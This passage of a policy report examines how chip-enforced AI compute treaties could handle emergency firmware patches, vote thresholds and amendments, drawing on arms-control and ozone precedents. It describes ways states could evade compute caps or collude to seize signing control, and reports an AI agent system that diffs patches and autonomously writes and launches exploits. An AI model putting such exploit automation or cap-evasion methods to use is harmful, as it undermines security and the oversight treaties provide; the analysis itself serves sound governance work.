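But it also makes enforcement much weaker, because when e is 1, a state that can license its own chips can keep issuing licences that accept the old firmware. Requiring two signatures would make that harder, but would again make it possible for other states to shut down its chips. No value of e both protects a state from being shut down by all the others and lets those others force it to accept a new rule.

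Petrie and colleagues think it best, at least at first, to use flexHEGs for verification without forced updates. As a compromise, they also suggest letting owners voluntarily bind their chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, with no early withdrawal. When the period ends, the restrictions lapse and the chip keeps working. States could promise to renew their commitments some time before they run out, so that if one state failed to renew, the others would have warning while the old limits still applied.

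## Emergency security patches under multi-party approval

A fix for a serious flaw in treaty firmware can't wait for the next scheduled release. Until devices receive the fix, an operator might use the flaw to stop the operation counter, or a spy might use it to copy an AI model. Aarne and Petrie warn that a single firmware flaw could let a state compromise large numbers of devices quickly, and that this risk may make states less willing to rely on chips that enforce rules.

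A saboteur could also claim an emergency to rush the approvers. If five states normally spend weeks reading and rebuilding each release, a dishonest one could describe an update that makes the hardware miscount as an urgent repair and ask the others to skip most of the checks.

### How long devices stay exposed

Patching a flaw has six stages, from the first report to the last repaired device. The table gives illustrative durations for a company that signs alone and for a treaty that requires all five approvers to sign.

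| Stage | What happens | One vendor | Five states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The developers confirm a report of the flaw | 2 days | 2 days |
| Fix | They write and test a repair | 10 days | 10 days |
| Rebuild | The signers compile the source, and the states compare hashes | 1 day | 3 days |
| Approval | The signers review the change and sign | 1 day | 21 days |
| Delivery | The signed file reaches every data centre | 1 day | 2 days |
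| Installation | Operators install it on every device | 14 days | 14 days |
| Total | | 29 days | 52 days |

Approvers can review at the same time, so the approval stage ends when the last required signature arrives. Suppose the five states take 2, 3, 5, 9 and 21 days. Approval then takes 21 days if all five must sign, 9 days under a 4-of-5 rule and 5 days under a 3-of-5 rule. With the other stages included, the totals are 52, 40 and 36 days.

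Preparing and delivering a patch can take longer than approving it. AMD needed nobody else's signature, but it took 83 days to send customers a fix for the flaw in its microcode check. A 21-day joint approval would have lengthened that wait by about a quarter.

The harm from a delay depends on the flaw. In the earlier example, 50,000 accelerators perform about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations a day. If a flaw let them run uncounted, the operator could perform 5 × 10²⁵ hidden operations, half the treaty's cap, during the 23 extra days in the table. A flaw that exposed a one-terabyte model would be far more urgent, because a single fast data-centre link could transfer the whole model in 80 seconds.

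Installation may also take longer than for ordinary products, because a prover might prefer to keep a flaw that halves its reported operation count and could delay the patch until its licence expired.

### Telling rivals about the flaw

A company that finds a flaw in its own product can try to keep it secret until the patch is ready. But treaty approvers can't responsibly sign a patch without seeing what it changes, and the change reveals the flaw. If a patch widens a counter from 8 bytes to 12, any competent reader can work out that the old counter could overflow.

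In the example, outsiders learn of the flaw in the vendor's firmware when the patch is released, 15 days before the last device is patched. The five states learn of the flaw in their firmware when they receive the source to rebuild, 40 days before the last device is patched. One of them could exploit the flaw during those 40 days, and could extend that period by refusing to sign.

A state may gain little by refusing to sign a patch if the flaw only lets states hide operations, because the flaw stays open on every state's chips and all the approvers know about it. Refusing is more tempting if the flaw lets outsiders break into devices. A state could then disconnect its own devices, attack everyone else's, and withhold its signature for as long as the attack was useful.

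Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of when cheating pays. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning an unrestricted AI race is worth U. The race ends in catastrophe with probability d. Otherwise, the state that cheats first wins with probability w, and losing is worth nothing. Cheating then pays if

U × (1 − d) × w > 1

With U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, cheating is worthwhile for a state only if w exceeds 0.74. Using a flaw for a few days seems unlikely to give the state such good odds, but keeping the flaw open for months might. The threshold is sensitive to U and falls to 0.56 when U = 2.

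Governments already collect information about security flaws. US agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days. A reviewer's government may therefore learn of a flaw in the verification firmware even if the reviewer wants to keep it confidential.

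The order in which people learn of a flaw can cause disputes too. Google researchers told Intel about the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre in June 2017. Before the flaws became public in January 2018, Intel informed some large customers, including the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, but not the US government. No evidence emerged that anyone had misused the information, but American lawmakers demanded an explanation. Treaty developers could avoid such disputes by sending each flaw report to all approvers at the same time. They could also put the report's hash in the public log to help show later when the report existed.

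Even parties with a common interest struggle to keep such a secret. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, describes how researchers at the security company Calif found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind perhaps 70% of websites, through an OpenAI programme in August 2026. OpenAI, the security company Wiz and others verified the flaws, and the group tried to keep them secret until the patches were ready on 21 October. But attackers made their first attempts on 17 October, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, and mass attacks began shortly after the release. The defenders' head start lasted 11 weeks at most, whether the attackers heard of the flaws or found them independently.

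European law now sets deadlines for some of these disclosures. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who learn that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product have had to send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a national response team receives the warning and passes it to its counterparts wherever in the EU the product is on sale. The team may delay this in exceptional cases on security grounds. Jones Day (2026) notes that the reporting duties also cover products already on the market, although most of the Act's other duties start in December 2027.

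These deadlines would not apply to a flaw that nobody had yet exploited. The Act also exempts products made exclusively for national security or defence, and it is unclear whether a treaty device in a commercial data centre would be exempt. If it were not, European governments could learn of an attack on the devices before the other approvers did. A treaty should therefore require the manufacturer to notify every approver at the same time as the European authorities.

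### AI leaves less time

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's figure for the average time from a patch to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, with an estimate of −7 days for 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, attacks began before the patch came out. The average includes only flaws that attackers exploited, many of them in equipment that anyone on the internet could reach. A guarantee processor in an air-gapped data centre is much harder for an outsider to attack, but its own operator can reach it easily.

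Attackers have also automated the step from patch to attack. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google found a server running AI agents called exploit_agent. The agents compare a web application's code before and after a patch, look for the flaw that the patch repairs, then write and launch an attack without human involvement. Google also counted 22 exploits of flaws that had no patch yet, known as zero-days, in August 2026, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025.

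The same comparison would work on treaty firmware, because the parties publish its source so that others can rebuild it. For an urgent patch, the approvers could log the binary's hash immediately and publish the source only after the deadline for installation. Outsiders who obtained the patch would then have to compare binaries, which takes more work. The delay would not stop the approvers from comparing the source, because they need it to review the patch.

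AI also makes it more likely that someone else will find the flaw while the approvers are deliberating. If another party has a 1% chance of finding it each day, the chance of discovery is 25% over the vendor's 29 days and 41% over the treaty's 52. If better AI tools doubled the daily chance to 2%, the figures would be 44% and 65%.

Defenders can use the same AI tools, but repairs have not sped up as much as attacks. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), security researcher Justin Cappos says AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. Scans of open-source projects by Anthropic's model also suggest this, since fixes reached the projects for only a small share of the confirmed flaws.

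### Fewer signatures in an emergency

If a device accepts fewer signatures on emergency patches to save time, an attacker needs only that smaller number to install any update, because the device can check signatures but not whether an emergency exists. Suppose that an ordinary update needs all five approvers and an emergency patch needs any three. Three conspirators can label their update as urgent, so the device is only as secure as it would be under a 3-of-5 rule for every update.

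Assuming the same 5% risk of theft per key as earlier, the chance that a thief obtains enough keys rises from about 1 in 3 million to 1 in 860. The damage could also be permanent, because Petrie and Aarne allow updates to change who approves later updates. Three states could therefore use one emergency patch to remove the other two from the list of approvers.

To prevent this, the device could accept emergency patches only for certain components. These would have to exclude the update checker, the list of approvers, the emergency rule itself and the kernel that keeps components apart. But the worst flaws are likely to be in these excluded parts. In a well-designed device, three approvers could safely patch a network driver because a faulty driver can't falsify a report. For the same reason, a flaw in the driver would rarely be an emergency.

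A more useful power for a small quorum is to disable functions. All five approvers could agree in advance on a list of functions that a device can temporarily do without, such as a network port or one type of message. Three signatures would then be enough to disable a listed function, but not to add code. Conspirators could still disrupt work this way, so any disabling would need a time limit.

Some blockchain projects make emergency changes quickly without lowering the number of signatures required. Arbitrum, an Ethereum-based network, has a 12-member security council, and any nine members can change the network's software immediately in an emergency. The council must explain its actions afterwards. An ordinary change needs a public vote and several waiting periods, which take weeks. L2BEAT, a group that assesses such networks, expects security councils to require signatures from at least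 75% of their members.

Nine people can sign within hours because they have their keys to hand and don't need a government's permission. They also all want the network to survive, which makes them an imperfect model for rival states. A treaty could still copy how they save time by keeping a 4-of-5 rule for emergency repairs to trusted code, skipping the usual waiting period in the log, and having each government pre-authorise an official to sign.

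### Patches that expire unless others ratify them

Another option is to let three approvers issue a patch that lapses after, say, 14 days unless the other two also sign. If the device returns to the previous version when the patch lapses, the original flaw comes back, and rollback protection might block the return anyway. If the device stops working instead, one approver can shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign.

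The parties could avoid that threat by letting a smaller group extend the patch. But if the three who approved the patch can also extend it, they can keep it in force indefinitely without ratification. Requiring four signatures for an extension would prevent both problems, unless two approvers refused together or four conspired.

Even a short-lived malicious patch can do a lot of damage. In 14 days, 50,000 accelerators could perform 3 × 10²⁵ uncounted operations, 30% of the cap, and a thief would need far less time to copy a model. The conspirators might also sign a second emergency patch on day 13, then a third. A device could refuse a second emergency patch until the approvers had ratified the first, but honest approvers sometimes need a second patch quickly, as Supermicro did when its first repair was incomplete. Instead, the second patch could require four signatures. The code that enforces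 these limits, including the timer, must be where emergency patches cannot alter it.

### Testing before a patch reaches every device

A patch can cause more disruption than the flaw it repairs. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its protection software. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. On many of them, someone had to delete the file by hand before the computer would work again. The file made the software look for 21 input values when the software had only 20, and a bug in CrowdStrike's checking tool let the mistake through.

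CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it sent configuration files to everyone at once. If a treaty let fewer approvers sign parameter changes, those changes would still need testing, even though they contain no new code.

Firmware patches have gone wrong in the same way. In January 2018 Intel released microcode to protect processors against Spectre, then on 22 January asked computer makers and cloud companies to stop installing it because it was causing unexpected restarts.

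The evidence from November 2026 is weaker than some headlines suggested, because an official has blamed a security patch of this kind on the record for only one of the month's outages. In that case, the US National Security Agency lost a classified internal network on 17 November. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems had failed to come back up after the agency patched the PHP flaws, but the agency said the network had gone down during routine maintenance. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) relays a report from anonymous sources that bank executives had also blamed repairs to flaws found by AI. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the government had no indication that the month's outages were linked. Microsoft traced its own outage on 11 November partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that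 it had begun installing in the summer, so a slow release does not catch every fault either.

Staged release limits the damage from faults that appear quickly. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Under a treaty, the states would have to decide whose devices go first. The first state to install a patch risks installing a faulty one, and the last stays exposed to a flaw that its rivals know about. Choosing 1% of the devices in every state at random would spread both risks among the states. The approvers could then wait a day before moving to 10% and two more days before releasing the patch to everyone, which would add three days to the exposure.

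### Safe modes and standing review teams

Many website owners took their sites offline before the PHP patches arrived, according to Krazit. Approvers could give treaty devices a less drastic option by reviewing and signing a safe mode in advance. This mode might let a data centre run finished models that the parties had already approved, but block new training. Three approvers could turn it on for everyone, and any owner could turn it on for their own devices. Nobody would have to reveal the flaw to turn it on, so the developers could write and test the patch while the most dangerous uses were blocked.

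The baseline ruleset in the flexHEG design, a permanently permitted set of stricter rules, could serve as such a safe mode. However, Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very hard to build into early versions. They add that the approvers could not repair a flaw in the permanent version without the users' cooperation. A safe mode also offers no protection if it depends on the faulty component. If the flaw were in the kernel, the only safe response might be to disconnect the devices or switch them off.

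Three allied states could abuse a shared safe mode to halt a rival's training. To limit this, the device could leave safe mode automatically after seven days and be blocked from re-entering it for a month, unless four approvers signed to extend or re-enter it. A false alarm that halted training for a week would be expensive, but conspirators could not use it to install code.

The approvers can save more time by having reviewers ready than by requiring fewer signatures. Each state could keep reviewers on call who already know the code and have a tested build environment and access to the state's signing key. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five staff, so keeping two on duty from each of five states would take about 50 people, which would cost little compared with the data centres they would protect.

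During an emergency, the reviewers could work together in a closed building, with no outside communication until the patch was ready to send. Isolating them would make it harder for a reviewer to pass details of the flaw to an intelligence agency. This arrangement would work only if their governments had authorised them to sign without asking for instructions, and some governments might refuse to give up that control.

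If such a team cut the rebuild from 3 days to 1 and approval from 21 days to 2, the total in the example would fall from 52 days to 31, only two more than for the single vendor. The period in which rivals know of the flaw before every device has the patch would fall from 40 days to 19, including 14 for installation. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day the patches came out working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked. A treaty's register of chips would show which devices were affected, and attestation would show whether the patch had worked.

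## Who may amend the rules that chips enforce

An emergency patch restores a limit that the parties have already agreed on. Other updates change the limit or who decides on it, and devices accept them if they carry the same signatures. States normally amend a treaty by negotiating, voting and, for important changes, asking their parliaments to ratify them. If chips enforce the treaty, anyone who can collect enough signatures on an update can change the treaty's practical effect without any of those steps.

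### Repairs, new values and new rules

A repair changes the code but keeps the rule's meaning, such as storing the operation count in 12 bytes because 8 are too few. A new value changes a number within a range that the treaty allows, such as lowering a training cap from 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Any other change is a new rule, such as requiring tests of models during training or changing the list of approvers.

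Under the tiered thresholds that Petrie and Aarne suggest, a new value would need a smaller majority than a change to the whole system. A device can enforce this distinction by checking that the value is within the allowed range, but it can't distinguish a repair from a new rule, because no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. The approvers have to decide which one an update is, and they will often disagree because the classification determines how many signatures the update needs.

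A bug fix can change a limit. Petrie and Aarne warn against a counting error that shows how. One accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each keeps a single running total, the second reports 3,000, and the first adds this to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although the true total is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne's log avoids this error by keeping a separate entry for each accelerator.

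Suppose treaty devices used the single total by mistake and overcounted large training runs in the same proportion. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would then stop a run after 6 × 10²⁵ real ones. A programmer who corrected the counter would fix a bug, but would also let every state train with two thirds more computation.

Whether this counts as a repair depends on what the negotiators meant. If they chose 10²⁶ by estimating how much computation a dangerous model would need, the correction makes the device match the treaty. If they based it on the totals that existing devices had reported for known models, the limit they had in mind was 6 × 10²⁵. But lowering the cap to that number in the same update would take away 40% of the allowance of a developer whose accelerators exchanged little data, and whose runs the old counter had measured almost correctly.

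A new value for one number can also weaken the limit set by another. An operator could evade a cap by stopping a run just below it, exporting the half-trained model and loading it again as fresh data. To slow this down, Petrie and Aarne suggest that devices wait, perhaps for three months, before accepting large amounts of outside data. Under a cap of 10²⁶, a run of 10²⁷ operations would need ten restarts and take at least 30 months. If the treaty allowed any delay between a day and six months, a small majority could choose one day and cut the total wait to ten days without changing the cap. Reviewers would therefore have to test each range against every permitted value of the other numbers.

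A formal specification would settle some of these arguments. The approvers could treat an update as a repair only if the specification is unchanged and a proof shows that the new code meets it. If the specification requires the stored count to equal the number of operations performed, both the 12-byte count and the corrected total qualify as repairs. But if the negotiators had copied the faulty sum into the specification, correcting it would require an amendment.

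### Vetoes and votes

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign every new rule. They favour this because rules would then reflect real agreement about risks instead of one group's political aims. However, the approver most willing to take risks limits how strict the rules can be. A larger group is more likely to include a very risk-tolerant member and takes longer to agree.

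The main alternative is to require k of n votes for an update, with some states holding more votes than others. Petrie and Aarne's Algorithm 1 would then have to add up votes instead of counting names. Aarne and Petrie think even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote for itself.

To find out when a state can block an update alone, suppose that it has v votes and refuses to sign. The others have n − v votes. The update fails if that is less than k:

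n − v < k, so v > n − k

Votes are whole numbers, so the state needs at least n − k + 1 of them.

Aarne and Petrie give the number of votes needed to block an update as n − k, which is one too few. With five votes and a threshold of four, n − k is 1. But if a state with one vote refuses, the other four can still sign, and the device installs the update, so blocking it takes two votes. Under unanimity, where k equals n, their formula gives zero, which would let a state with no votes block an update.

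This small error could take away a state's veto. Suppose that A and B have three votes each, C has two, and D and E have one each, for a total of ten. The negotiators want A and B each to have a veto. If they used n − k, they would set the threshold at seven, when it should be eight.

| Who refuses | Votes left | Threshold of 7 | Threshold of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | Passes | Blocked |
| C | 8 | Passes | Passes |
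| D and E | 8 | Passes | Passes |
| C and D | 7 | Passes | Blocked |
| A and D | 6 | Blocked | Blocked |

Aarne and Petrie point out that if a state has no veto, the others could write a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by that state, perhaps to force it to share its technology. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block such rules, which would bring the system close to unanimity among the major powers. But some states may want a supermajority to be able to restrain a country that is pulling too far ahead. They might accept the risk to themselves if none of them could predict which country that would be.

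Updates that change who approves later updates need the most protection. Under a 4-of-5 rule, states A, B, C and D could sign an update that removes E and lowers the threshold to three. A, B and C could then remove D and lower it to two, and A and B could remove C. C and D would each have signed the update that made their removal possible. After these three valid updates, two states would control every device.

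Requiring unanimity for changes to the list and the thresholds would prevent this, even if ordinary rules needed only four signatures. The code that enforces this requirement would need the same protection, or four states could delete it. But under unanimity, if one approver lost its key or its government collapsed, the others could never change the list again.

### Limits on what approvers can do later

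Vetoes protect the states that have them, but smaller states and chip owners would need limits that no number of signatures could override. The flexHEG reports discuss several such limits.

A baseline ruleset is the permanent fallback for a device whose rules have expired. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. The baseline might allow any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous, provided the devices can confirm that its outside connection is too slow for it to join a larger cluster. It might also allow specific workloads that some authority has signed as safe, such as running a particular finished model with its safeguards in place.

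A baseline would make it easier for states to give up their vetoes, because a state that disliked a new rule could fall back on the baseline. Aarne and Petrie still doubt that a major state would indefinitely accept having no way to do frontier research. They add that the baseline's level is hard to choose, because a generous one leaves little for the treaty to govern and a very strict one is hardly better than none.

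A flaw in the baseline could also do lasting damage, because owners can refuse the repair. If the baseline allows clusters of 100 accelerators, each performing 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one cluster would take 63 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A flaw that let 500 such clusters join unnoticed would reduce that to 46 days, and owners who refused the repair could keep using the flaw for as long as their chips worked.

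Permanent approval of a workload carries a similar risk, because people may not discover what a model can do until after its release. Petrie and colleagues also warn that a state that could approve its own workloads could exempt itself from the international rules.

The first ruleset could restrict what later ones may contain. A device can easily enforce a numerical promise, such as never lowering the cap below 10²⁵ operations. Aarne and Petrie consider it much harder to express the promise that states would care about most, which is that future rules will not favour or harm particular countries.

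For example, suppose that one country's chips mostly use 8-bit numbers and its rival's use 16-bit numbers. A rule that counts every operation equally could favour the rival if an 8-bit operation does less useful work. Even a promise about the numerical cap is weak unless it also covers the counter, because an update could leave the cap at 10²⁵ but count every operation twice. Permanently protecting the counter from changes would prevent this, but it would also stop the approvers from repairing the counter.

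A ratchet lets rules become looser over time but never stricter. The designers could create one by leaving out forced updates, because owners would install only the updates that gave them more freedom. Owners would then never have to fear an abusive new rule. But the approvers could not respond to evidence of a new danger, add a new kind of enforcement or make anyone install a security fix.

Aarne and Petrie describe one situation in which a ratchet might make sense. After a major AI accident, states might agree to ban all large workloads except those they knew to be safe, and then add exceptions as they learned more. The first restricted chips could go to data centres that run approved models, and research could move to them later. Newer devices could be built not to share advanced models with chips on old firmware, which would give owners a reason to update.

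Better training methods would still weaken a fixed limit. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, then after five years a run of 10²⁶ operations would achieve what once took 3.2 × 10²⁷. The approvers could not lower the limit to compensate.

### Accepting vetoes, or only reporting

The parties could accept vetoes instead of trying to remove them, following Aarne and Petrie's argument that advanced AI should need every major power's consent. Vetoes would apply to research chips, while users such as hospitals and power companies could keep running finished models under a baseline that prevents research.

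This argument works only if the research chips stop when the approvers disagree. If the old rules continued instead, a veto would help whoever wanted looser rules.

Aarne and Petrie also give reasons why an agreement based on reporting alone may be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules. With the values used earlier in their model, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater's chance of winning an AI race exceeds 0.74.

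When chips only report, a state that catches its rival cheating can immediately use its own chips without limits, which keeps the cheater's chance of winning close to 0.5. But if chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly found a way around them can race ahead while its rivals are still bound by them. If that raised its chance of winning to 0.8, cheating would be worthwhile.

The 0.8 is only an illustration, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge arguments for enforcement. A reporting agreement could collapse suddenly, because all the chips would be free for dangerous work as soon as one state left. Enforcement would also be safer if a few hours of cheating could give a state a decisive lead, although they did not find that plausible in April 2025.

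When devices report measurements instead of enforcing a limit, the limit exists only in the treaty, so states can change it without new firmware, as long as the devices already measure what the new limit covers. States would still need to agree on corrections to the counter, because these change what the reports mean.

### How existing treaties handle technical changes

Arms control and environmental treaties also separate technical changes from amendments. Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a majority of all member states to vote for an amendment and none to vote against it. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it.

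A faster procedure covers administrative and technical changes to the convention's annexes, including all changes to its lists of chemicals. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, recommends whether to adopt a change. A favourable recommendation becomes final if no state objects within 90 days. If a state objects, the proposal goes to the full conference, which can approve it by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails.

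The council also examines whether a proposal is technical, and the conference decides if states disagree. Some provisions, such as the rules for inspections at short notice, are excluded from the faster procedure. A chip treaty could copy both ideas by naming a body that classifies updates and listing the components that a small majority may never change.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals changed for the first time after someone used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) describes how Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of these agents that October. The council recommended their proposal but not a rival one from Russia, and Russia objected within the 90 days allowed. Russia later dropped a disputed part of its own proposal, and the conference adopted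 both proposals by consensus in November 2019.

The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW (2019), the organisation that implements the convention. The process took about 20 months. In ITV News' *Novichok added to banned list of chemical weapons after Salisbury poisoning* (2019), the organisation's director-general, Fernando Arias, called the changes the first update to the convention's Annex on Chemicals. Member states had not needed an update for 22 years, but a chip treaty might need several a year.

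The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, can bind a state that voted against a change. *Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), lets the parties tighten limits on chemicals already covered. If they try to reach consensus and fail, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries with special terms under the protocol and a majority of the other parties. These "adjustments" bind all parties, normally six months after the official notice. Adding a new chemical requires the slower amendment procedure.

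Under an earlier version of the rule, which UNEP publishes, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so a country responsible for more than half could have blocked any adjustment. An amendment, also on UNEP's site, later replaced this condition with the two separate majorities. If a chip treaty weighted votes by computing capacity, a state with more than half the world's AI chips would have the same power to block changes.

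The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) is the closest precedent for approving a measuring device. It lets states fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it with cameras that cannot distinguish objects less than 30 centimetres apart. Every party may help to certify an aircraft and its sensors before they fly. The parties can also agree to permit better sensors without amending the treaty, but any party can block the decision.

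In September 2018, specialists from 23 countries (72 people, according to the Russian news agency TASS) examined a new Russian aircraft, the Tu-214, at an airfield near Moscow. *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that only the United States refused to sign the aircraft's certificate, and that it gave no reason. The same digital camera had been approved under the treaty for two other Russian aircraft in 2016. A US official later told senators that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. The United States signed 13 days after its refusal.

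The camera's resolution was within the legal limit, which the Russian Foreign Ministry says is the same for film and digital cameras. But Defense News' *US, Russia remain at impasse over nuclear treaty flights* (2018) reports that US officials and lawmakers had worried for two years that digital sensors would give Russia an advantage. An approver of treaty firmware could likewise agree that an update follows the rules but refuse to sign it because it helps a rival.

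A separate dispute did more damage that year. Georgia refused any allocation of flights that included a Russian flight over its territory, as BITS (2018), a Berlin research centre, explains. Under the treaty, the previous year's allocation continues if the parties can't agree within three weeks. Regular flights still stopped for 2018, and the parties did not agree until 22 October. A chip could apply such a fallback without waiting for states to cooperate.

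| Procedure | Can one state block it? | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: amendment | Yes | 30 days after the last required ratification |
| Chemical weapons: technical change | No, but it can send it to the conference | Normally 180 days after notice of approval |
| Ozone layer: adjustment | No | Normally six months after official notice |
| Open Skies: better sensors | Yes | The treaty sets no delay |
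| Open Skies: amendment | Yes | 60 days after ratification |

### From a legal decision to a signature

A chip treaty could borrow a different procedure for each kind of update.

| Update | Legal step before anyone signs | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | A technical body certifies that the rule's meaning stays the same | Certification of Open Skies sensors |
| New value within the range | The parties adopt the value and its start date | Montreal Protocol adjustment |
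| New rule or new approver | States ratify an amendment and it enters into force | Chemical Weapons Convention amendment |

The order of ratification and signing matters because a device can check signatures but not whether a parliament has ratified an amendment. If the approvers signed new firmware on the day that diplomats agreed the amendment's text, operators could install it long before the amendment became law. If a parliament then rejected the amendment, the signatures would still be valid. Enough approvers to block the update should therefore withhold their signatures until the amendment is in force. They could then sign firmware with a later start date built in, to give operators time to install it.

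The signed file could also contain a hash of the legal decision. Anyone reading the public log could then check which decision an update was supposed to carry out, and would notice an update without a hash. Each state would need its own rules on who may authorise a signature. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states write protections against abuse into their national laws, or even their constitutions.

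### When the treaty and the code disagree

The code installed on a chip may allow more than the treaty does. Suppose a treaty lowers its cap on training to 5 × 10²⁵ operations on 1 March, but some chips have licences that let them use the old limit until the end of May. A state that trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations in April breaks the treaty, even though its chips allowed it. The treaty should state that a chip's permission does not excuse a violation.

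Costanzi and Koblentz explain that using Novichok agents as weapons was illegal even before they were added to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list, because the convention bans using any toxic chemical to cause harm. Listing them made them subject to declarations and inspections. A chip treaty could similarly forbid any attempt to evade the cap, including methods that the firmware does not detect.

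Code that is stricter than the law creates a harder problem. In the double-counting example, a chip stops a lawful run after 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Even if the owner wins the legal argument, restarting the run requires a signed update, which rivals who benefit from the error may refuse to sign.

Under Open Skies, states that suspect a sensor no longer matches its certificate notify the others. The state responsible for the aircraft must correct any fault and, if asked, demonstrate the sensor in flight. If doubts remain, the parties can take the matter to the treaty's commission. To test a chip, inspectors could run a workload of exactly 3,000 operations and see whether the counter reports 5,000. But repairing a treaty chip requires other states' signatures, whereas the state responsible for an aircraft can repair it alone. The treaty could oblige approvers to sign any repair that the technical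 body has certified, though only political pressure could make them comply.

A state may also leave the treaty. The Open Skies Treaty allows withdrawal with six months' notice, and the United States left in November 2020. Russia finalized its decision to withdraw the following June (Rammer 2021, *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*). Aarne and Petrie consider it an advantage that no state can cancel enforced rules alone, and they expect a departing state to need time to make unrestricted chips. But a state that left lawfully would still own chips that enforced a treaty it no longer belonged to.

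If a state left the treaty, its public key would remain in the other members' devices. Under unanimity, the remaining members could not adopt any new rule without that state's signature, including the update that removed its key. The treaty could let the others remove a departed member without its signature, but the device can't check whether a state has really left, so they could use the same exception to expel one that wanted to stay.
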